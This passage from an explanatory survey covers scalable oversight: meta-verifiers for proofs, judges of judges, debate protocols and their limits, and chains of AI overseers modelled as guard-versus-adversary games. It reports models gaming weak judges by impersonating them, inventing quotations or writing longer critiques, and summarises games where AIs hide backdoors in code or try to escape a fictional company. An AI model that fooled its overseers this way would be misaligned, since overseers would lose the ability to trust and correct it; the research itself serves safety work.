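*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) makes it possible to count how often a verifier reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The benchmark includes 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. Experts judged each proof, explained their verdict and located the errors, separating fatal ones from those that a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and gave their reasons, and a meta-verifier compared each model's report with the expert's.

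| Model | Valid proofs accepted, % | Invalid proofs rejected, % | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons were inadequate about a quarter of the time. Across all the models, counting only rejections with sound reasons lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The weakness that Shao and colleagues found in their reward is therefore common in practice, including among leading models of mid-2026, and tests that check only a verifier's verdicts will overstate its ability.

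The meta-verifier in this test was gpt-oss-120b, the model in the last row. When it judged proofs by itself, it accepted 61% of the invalid ones. As a meta-verifier, it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, because it was given the expert's verdict and explanation and only had to decide whether two texts made the same points. Kong and colleagues describe this comparison as relatively straightforward. Checking a critique can therefore be much easier than checking the work, but here it was easier because the meta-verifier had the answer, not because it was one level higher.

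Kong and colleagues also used these comparisons to train a verifier, which they tested on 94 proofs not used in training. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When the reward also depended on its reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Unlike the DeepSeek result, this suggests that checking a verifier's reasons can improve its verdicts, though the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. The final system gained more by running the verifier eight times and accepting a proof only if every run accepts it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by two points.

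The benchmark also casts some doubt on the idea behind the hypothesis, that checking is easier than doing. On problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to overall skill at checking them, with a rank correlation of 0.21 (1 would mean the same ranking on both). The better proof writers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, but some also rejected many valid ones. When GPT-5.5 failed to write a correct proof, it had most often chosen the wrong strategy. Faulty reasoning was less common, and incomplete arguments were rare. Yet faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs it accepted as a verifier, so a model can overlook a kind of mistake in someone else's work that it avoids in its own.

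If the correct answer is known, the top level of oversight may not need to be a model. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to judge whether an image matches its description. In one version, the verifier explained each error in words, and a language model compared the explanation with a known correct one. In the other, the verifier drew a box around the error, and a fixed rule measured how much the box overlapped with a known correct one.

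The two versions performed almost identically. On a standard test, one verifier's score rose from 0.650 to 0.662 with the language model as judge and to 0.661 with the rule. The rule took about a thousandth of the time per example and left no second model for the verifier to exploit. The rule works because an error in an image has a location, which is not true of every gap in a proof.

Zhang and colleagues also found a drawback to multiplying the two rewards, as DeepSeek's formula does. A verifier gets no credit for its explanation when its verdict is wrong, so it learns little about explaining verdicts while its verdicts are still poor. Training the two skills on separate examples raised the same verifier's score from 0.661 to 0.668, and another's from 0.671 to 0.680.

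### Judges of judges

Many tasks, such as judging which of two essays is more helpful, have no answer key. Developers often use a language model as the judge, and some now use a second model to evaluate the first one's judgements. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work.

One approach, described in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), uses the upper level as a filter. Several models score each judgement, and the system keeps only those that score above a threshold. Silva and colleagues report that this raised precision by more than 15% on a benchmark of difficult comparisons, though they tested only 350 judgements. Someone also still has to decide the cases the filter discards.

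Another approach, Meta-Rewarding, uses a single model to answer questions, judge its own answers, and then act as a meta-judge, deciding which of its judgements are better. Each comparison becomes training data. Silva and colleagues report that the model's win rate on a standard test of answers rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the gains slowed in later rounds, and by the third round a bias in the meta-judge was preventing further progress. Despite attempts to correct it, the meta-judge kept favouring judgements according to the order in which it saw them. The model also improved little at judging answers it had not written.

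Silva and colleagues think meta-judging is a promising supplement to careful evaluation. They are much less hopeful about stacking layers of it, because models tend to share biases, and they conclude that meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". That fits the results from Wen and colleagues, whose model critics were far better at preserving an agreement than at correcting one. It fits DeepSeek's system less well, since that meta-verifier had mathematicians' scores to learn from and not just consistency.

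Without an answer key, developers usually decide whether to trust a judge by comparing its rankings with people's. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading. A judge may agree well with people when systems differ widely in quality, but every judge tested had worryingly low agreement when the systems were similar in quality. Developers mostly need to compare a new version of a system with a slightly older one, the kind of comparison on which the judges did worst. A meta-judge that passes the same kind of test could have the same weakness, hidden by its high overall score.

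## Does a longer or deeper debate give a more reliable verdict?

Debate turns nested critique into a contest. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, each attacking the other's previous move, and a judge who may know far less than either model decides which side won. The contest gives each model an incentive to find the other's mistakes. Without it, a model reviewing another model's answer has no particular incentive to look hard for mistakes, nor does a second reviewer have one to contradict the first.

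In the billing example, suppose a model called Bob objects that the coding agent's change lacks a null check. Alice, the model defending the change, replies that every customer has a record. Bob points out that the company deletes records when accounts close. Alice answers that the new function runs only on open accounts. An engineer can now settle the dispute by reading only the line that calls the function.

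In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They start from a regress like the one that arises when reviewers check other reviewers. A person may need help to see a flaw in an answer, the reported flaw may itself be flawed, and "flaws of flaws can have flaws". A debate ends when one side makes a statement that the judge can assess correctly and the other side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

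### What extra moves add in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, to analyze debate. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question.

| Moves before the verdict | What happens | Problems the judge can settle |
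|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | P |
| 1 | Alice proposes an answer and the judge checks it | NP |
| 2 | Bob replies before the judge decides | Σ₂P |
| n | Alice and Bob keep alternating | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The same, for longer | PSPACE |

In a two-move debate, Alice wins if she has a move that keeps the judge on her side whatever Bob replies. NP contains the problems whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists expect that each extra move lets a debate settle more problems, though nobody has proved it.

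A debate over how many primes are below 16 shows how debates narrow. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to split her count, and gives four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second.
2. She splits the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure again.
3. She splits the two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the latter.
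4. She now has to say that 14 or 15 is prime, and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one of them. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a range of a million numbers takes about 20 splits. Depth helps here because each move halves the range in dispute. But in the experiments on critiques of critiques, each added level of critique gave the judge more to read.

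Bob can steer the debate only if he knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. That is easy to work out below 16, but for very large ranges, the time needed by the best known method grows exponentially with the number of digits. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming optimal play from debaters with unlimited computing power. Real training would also have to find near-optimal play, and lying would have to be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that last condition as an empirical question.

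"AI Safety via Debate" reports a modest first experiment in which two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time. This raised the accuracy of a judge that saw only six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the programs could not lie about a pixel the way debaters can lie in an argument.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials in which both the debaters and the judges were people. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and shifted the meaning of their words, and rule changes dealt with these tactics. One of these changes, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since.

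Researchers could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the mistake. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably tell which unless he can factor the number.

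A deeper debate doesn't help Bob if he can't tell which step of an argument is wrong. In an argument with 1,024 steps, ten halvings lead the judge to the bad step if Bob knows where it is. If he doesn't, each halving is a guess, and he reaches the bad step about once in 1,024 debates. He also can't just insist that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking 100 of the steps at random would miss a single flaw 90% of the time.

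Factoring is an artificial case, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate. More worryingly, people built such arguments for every physics question in the study. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected several false premises to argue from.

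Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can show that an argument is sound only if the argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold up despite a few of them. They think many important decisions are not supported by such an argument. For example, years of experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, even if the expert can't write out steps that a layperson could verify.

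### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the debate shallower. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the main protocol has only three stages:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, step by step.
2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Obfuscation fails because Bob can go through the steps one by one. To defend the false claim about RSA-2048 this way, Alice would have to list every possible factor, and there are far too many. The honest side can always win with an amount of work close to the length of the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so the recursion ends after one objection.

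*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a judge has to read very little of the transcript. For example, in a calculation with about a million elementary steps (2²⁰), the judge needs only 23 bits, 20 to learn which step Bob disputes and three to compare that step's output with its two inputs. These results again assume all-powerful debaters, and they limit the judge's reading but not the length of the debate.

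Human judgements also vary from person to person. The 2023 protocol allows for this if small changes in the judgements cause only small changes in the outcome. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point moves the final probability by at most K points, the number of human judgements needed grows with K² and not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the protocol requires millions of samples of the disputed judgement, although fewer might be enough, since proofs of this kind rarely use the smallest numbers that would work.

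The main limitation is that Alice has to write everything out in a form that people could check if they had the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out version can be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. For a large software change, Alice would need to document how and why every line works, and the original attraction of a deep debate was that it avoided that work.

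### Making the other side find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the deep debate but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice is the prover, and Bob only estimates probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question. Bob estimates how likely each answer is, and Alice earns more the likelier he thinks hers is.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each combination of them being true.
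3. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim for a fixed number of rounds. Alice gains if Bob's later estimates show an error in the direction she named, and loses if they show one in the other direction.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's later estimates.

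Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess and would usually lose. In this version, he can estimate that exactly one subclaim is false, which gives each a 90% chance of being true and means the conclusion fails. Alice will most likely pursue a true subclaim, where his error is only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. She can't gain much unless she finds a real mistake in his estimates.

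Bob can therefore match Alice on average, even if her argument is obfuscated, using an amount of computation that depends on hers. An honest Alice can win whatever Bob does if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol errs towards rejection. This definition dates from July 2026, when three additional authors corrected an error in the original main theorem.

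In this protocol, the advantage of honesty becomes harder to detect as the debate gets deeper. Over d rounds of subclaims, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, that is 1/64 for two rounds and 1/4,096 for five. Bob's estimates have to become more precise to match, which multiplies the bound on his computation by at least 16 for every extra round. Splitting claims into more subclaims would reduce the number of rounds, but the same bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, or about a billion when q is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a clear saving over writing everything out only when ρ is much smaller than q.

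Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two debaters are needed. Debate requires the two to be equally able and one of them to be honest, which may not be realistic. The paper gives protocols in which a single model convinces the judge, as long as the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If it would hold with 1% of them wrong, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 judgements. No such protocol works for every computation, because the judge has to check every judgement when the conclusion depends on all of them. This is close to what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their trials. In both cases, the judge can check so little because the argument is robust.

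### What happens with real models

Early experiments gave mixed results, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In 2024, a team led by Akbir Khan found that debate helped judges who could not see the text in question. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit Khan's team found may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

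Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, another copy of it criticised its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this debate with consultancy, in which the first model argues for its solution without opposition. Debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

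Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect, and the verdicts with and without them agreed 94% to 99% of the time. In the pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones. The judges in those pairs also tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of these judges and found that it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

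Debate may do more during training, when models have time to learn how to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which is probably more useful than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

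Kenton and colleagues also tested an extra round in which the first model answered the critique. This gave no advantage with the normal judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the extra round did help, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. However, the critic invented quotations, and the first model responded with capital letters and accusations.

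Longer critiques can mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training by default produces models that fool the judge.

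### More rounds or more votes?

Other systems have several models discuss a case before reaching a verdict. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures how the number of debate rounds affects a system that judges whether a chatbot's responses are safe. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.

| Rounds of debate | Kappa | Cost relative to three rounds |
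|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 1.13 |

The first round provides about three-quarters of the total gain, and agreement falls slightly after the third. *RedDebate* (2025) reports a similar pattern in debates meant to make responses safer. Going from one round to five reduced errors only modestly. When the models could also draw on lessons from earlier debates, errors levelled off after three rounds.

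A fairer test of extra rounds is to compare them with a vote that takes the same effort. Elasky and colleagues made one such comparison by giving the judge two independent consultants, which roughly matched the computation of a debate. On the programming problems, the second consultant didn't close the gap with debate, so adding another advocate for an answer is a poor substitute for adding a critic.

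Voting does better when compared with discussion among judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Most of them chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, so some groups started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

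| Arrangement | Correct before, % | Correct at the end, % |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one answer | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The discussion did not make judges more accurate, since those in that group were already right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate, before they talked to each other. A vote would have taken less time than the discussion, but the plain vote was also not much more accurate than the individual answers that went into it, which were right about 61% of the time. The groups are also fairly small, with about 100 people in each of the original conditions.

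Discussion did more harm among models. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some of them to start from a false belief. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while a simple vote ended at 53.8%. When the panel could disagree, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had a wrong answer changed it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding more copies of the same model brought no significant gain.

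These results fit the earlier comparison of critiques with votes of equal effort, in which the second-order critique did only slightly better. A first independent objection is usually worth having. After that, another round seems justified only for a specific reason, such as that the judge is too weak to check the objection alone or that the panel members differ enough to correct each other.

### Judges who already trust the answer

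Most debate experiments give the judge no reason beforehand to favour either side. In practice, an overseer often knows which answer the system prefers and that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. All could question it freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

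Reading both sides brought no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Those cases matter most for oversight, and an average over mostly correct answers can hide such a benefit. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had seemed to show people successfully overseeing a model through conversation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't prove that the extra conversation misled them. The earlier success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy becomes less useful as models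 come to know more than their overseers.

### Accepting only on passed checks

If persuasion can mislead a judge, one remedy is to give it no weight in the verdict. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method in which a person questions a single model but counts only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. The model's explanations can help the person decide what to check, but they don't count as evidence. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or the allotted rounds run out.

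Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model says and however the person chooses the questions. But a true claim can also fail a check if the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim passes each check at most half the time and a true claim at least 98% of the time.

| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
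|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

A company that wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones should require exactly five checks. If the checks were less reliable, there might be no number that meets both targets. Adding checks also gives a person with limited time less time for each one, which makes each check less reliable. But small checks are often easier to do well. In an example with assumed levels of difficulty, Zhang and colleagues show that several random tests of a matrix multiplication can meet both targets even when doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not.

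The guarantee depends on each check having a reasonable chance of exposing a false claim. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check misses the problem 99% of the time. Reducing the risk of accepting the schedule to below 5% would take about 300 independent random checks, so checking all 100 requirements once would be better. A single hidden flaw is as hard to find this way as in a debate. The method works best when a test can detect an error anywhere in the work, as the matrix test can.

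Zhang and colleagues have so far tried the procedure only with a second model in place of the person. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers this second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The guarantee also requires knowing how often people make mistakes on such checks, which each application would still have to measure.

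## How many steps should a chain of overseers have?

A judge can be weaker than the debaters and still reach the right verdict, but there is probably a limit to how much weaker. One way around this limit is for people to oversee a system slightly more capable than they are, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the system they want to control. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. "Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. If any step fails, the whole chain fails. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the overseer and the system are closer in ability, but it also means there are more steps that could fail.

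### Two proposals from 2018

The idea of a chain of overseers goes back at least to iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too hard for a person to do or judge alone. A person splits a question into parts, several copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model. This works only if a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy.

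Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem asks where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated, say, 32 times. The program splits this into two questions about 16 shuffles, and those into questions about eight. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because an answer at one level depends on several answers from the level below. The experiments didn't test whether people can split up messier problems.

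Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model learns from a person's feedback and then scores an agent's behaviour during training. Once the first agent is trained, it helps the person evaluate the second, which helps with the third, and so on. For example, a person who wants an agent to write a novel could use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar, and so judge the novel without reading all of it. Each assistant's job has to be simpler than the job it helps to evaluate.

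Leike and colleagues say it is an important open question whether errors accumulate along the chain or whether training can dampen them. They suggest that if the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by mathematical induction that every agent is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent makes the next one aligned. But induction requires every step to hold without exception, and even small chances of failure at each step add up over a long chain.

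### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels and colleagues try to measure how often a step holds. They treat it as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", usually a more capable system that tries to get past the guard. Both have Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the guard's rating is R_G and its opponent's is R_H,

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_H − R_G)/400)).

A guard wins 50% of games against an opponent with the same rating, about 24% if it is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% if it is rated 400 points lower.

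Engels and colleagues give each language model two ratings for a game, one for each role, based on matches between all pairs of models. They compare these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They assume that the rating for a role is low and flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability above some threshold, and flattens again once a model plays as well as the game allows. The ratings roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game, which models played by writing programs.

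The four games meant to resemble oversight gave different slopes.

| Game | What the guard does | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote on which player is the hidden Mafia member | Both roles improve, guards faster |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Inspects a program for a deliberately hidden fault | Both improve, guards much more slowly |
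| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, the escaping AI barely does |

The flat line in Debate is expected, because both debaters count as the guard's opponent, so extra ability helps the honest one as well as the dishonest one. It doesn't mean that strong models are no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, the guard wins whenever its opponent fails to produce a working backdoor. More capable models failed less often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the guard. The steep slope therefore reflects programming skill more than deception, and it may level off once models almost always produce a working backdoor.

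### Calculating the best number of steps

Suppose a company has a guard it trusts and wants to oversee a much stronger target. The general gap, G, is the target's general ability minus the guard's. The domain gap, D, is the target's rating as an adversary in the game minus the guard's rating as a guard. The company divides the general gap into n equal steps. The guard oversees a system G/n points more capable than itself, and if the oversight succeeds, that system becomes the guard for the next step.

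Assume that one extra point of general ability adds one point to either rating, and set the first guard's rating to 0.

1. The target's rating is D. A system that is less capable than the target has a lower rating by the same amount, so the first system in the chain, which is G/n points above the guard, has a rating of D − G + G/n.
2. At the next step, the new guard and the system it oversees are both G/n points more capable than the previous pair. Both ratings rise by G/n, so the difference between them stays the same.
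3. Every step therefore has the same rating gap, D − G + G/n.
4. If the steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the chance of success is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

With a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 300, a guard in a one-step chain faces the target directly, 300 points behind, and wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, the intermediate system has a rating of 50 as an adversary, so the guard is only 50 points behind and wins 42.9% of the time. The intermediate system, rated 250 as a guard, then faces the target, rated 300, and is also 50 points behind. Both steps succeed 18.4% of the time. A third step would make every game slightly favourable to the guard, but winning all three games is less likely than winning both games in the two-step chain.

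| Steps | Success with D = 300, % | Success with D = 0, % | Success with D = 500, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 65.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 66.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The general gap is 500 in every column. In the first case, two steps are best, though the chain still fails more than four times in five. When the first guard and the target are equally good at the game, three steps are best, with about a 66% chance of success. When the two gaps are equal, each extra step lowers the chance of success.

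G − D, the guard's advantage over a system of its own general ability, matters most. It is 200 points in the first case, 500 in the second and zero in the third. Dividing the chain into more steps can't raise the guard's chance of success at any step above its chance against an equal. That limit is 76% with an advantage of 200 points, so a very long chain is almost certain to fail somewhere. If the guard has no advantage, its chance at each step stays below 50%.

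A chain of overseers can help a lot when guards have a large advantage. If the domain gap is 500 and the general gap is 1,500, a guard beats a system of its own ability 99.7% of the time. The first guard would win 5% of the time against the target directly, while a chain of nine steps would succeed 93% of the time. The guard's advantage also explains why, for a fixed domain gap, a larger general gap makes oversight easier, a result that Engels and colleagues call counterintuitive. If the target needs 1,500 points of extra general ability to get 500 points ahead in the game, less capable systems must be rather bad at getting past a guard, and the chain can start with those.

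Engels and colleagues prove three results for equal slopes. As the game becomes very easy for the guard, the best number of steps approaches

G × ln(10) / 400,

or about one step for every 174 points of general gap. That gives 2.9 steps for a gap of 500 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. As the game becomes very hard for the guard, the best number falls to one. One step is also best whenever the two gaps are equal.

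### Estimates for the four games

The games have unequal slopes, so Engels and colleagues tried each number of steps from one to 20 and kept the best. For a general gap of 400, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses at random in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. In the other games, a guard playing at random would almost never win.

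In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap, because guards gain more from general ability than their opponents do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, opponents have the advantage over equally able guards because they gain more from added ability, and extra steps no longer help.

The estimates are extrapolations, because the 14 models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, well short of 400. Predictions for larger gaps depend even more on the lines staying straight. The team's blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success close to zero after a gap of about 1,000 points, but in the paper Debate levels off near 50%.

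Even a chain that usually works may not be enough if developers have to repeat it for every new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues calculate that if any failure is permanent and each repetition fails with probability p, the chance that developers are still in control falls to one half after ln(½)/ln(1 − p) repetitions. For a chain that succeeds 90% of the time, that is fewer than seven repetitions.

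### Does general ability make a better guard?

The chain model assumes that more capable models make better guards. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found little sign of this in a different task. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether an assistant had given a user another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case without false alarms. The models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%, and the more capable ones were not detectably better.

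With only nine models, the test could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. It is harder to dismiss the rise in the models' average, from 58.9% to 83.8%, when Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. A company with a weak guard might therefore gain more by giving it a better procedure than by replacing it with a more capable model. In the chain model, a better procedure increases the guard's advantage at every step.

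Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability because they record which answers people prefer. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the odd results among the weaker models in the counting game. If the ratings misrepresent ability, both the slopes and the meaning of "a gap of 400" are doubtful.

Another problem is that the adversaries were ordinary models following instructions to misbehave. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but couldn't do this with the proprietary ones. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often refused to play Wargames at all. A model that has learned over many attempts to get past a guard could be much harder to stop, so the flat lines for some adversaries may be weak evidence of how such a model would perform.

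A fixed judge can also distort the measurements. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that such a judge may find a smaller share of failures as models get stronger, and suggests comparing its results with those from judges that improve alongside the models. Wargames used a fixed judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated every game and decided whether the AI had escaped, whichever models were playing.

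### What if the steps are not independent?

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the outcome of one step does not affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single steps and that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or fade. This dependence can greatly change the best number of steps.

In the two-step example, each step succeeds 42.9% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 18.4% of the time. But if a single factor decides every step, such as whether the company's method of oversight is any good, then the steps all succeed or all fail together, and the chance for the whole chain is 42.9%. Adding steps would then keep raising the chance, to 55% with three and 61% with four. At the other extreme, dependence could reduce the chance to zero. If the only systems that pass the first step will make poor guards, the second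 step will fail whenever the first appears to succeed.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that recursive reward modelling and debate lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Each piece of evidence may be correct, but the overall judgement of safety can still be wrong if someone has misjudged how much the uncertainties overlap. Someone would therefore have to run whole chains of overseers and count how often they work from end to end, because measuring each step accurately isn't enough.

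As of late 2026, no one seems to have replicated the four games with newer models or tested a complete chain of guards against adversaries. Some later work cites the study without testing it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, summarises the study's question and describes its own method as complementary.

### Chains of teachers

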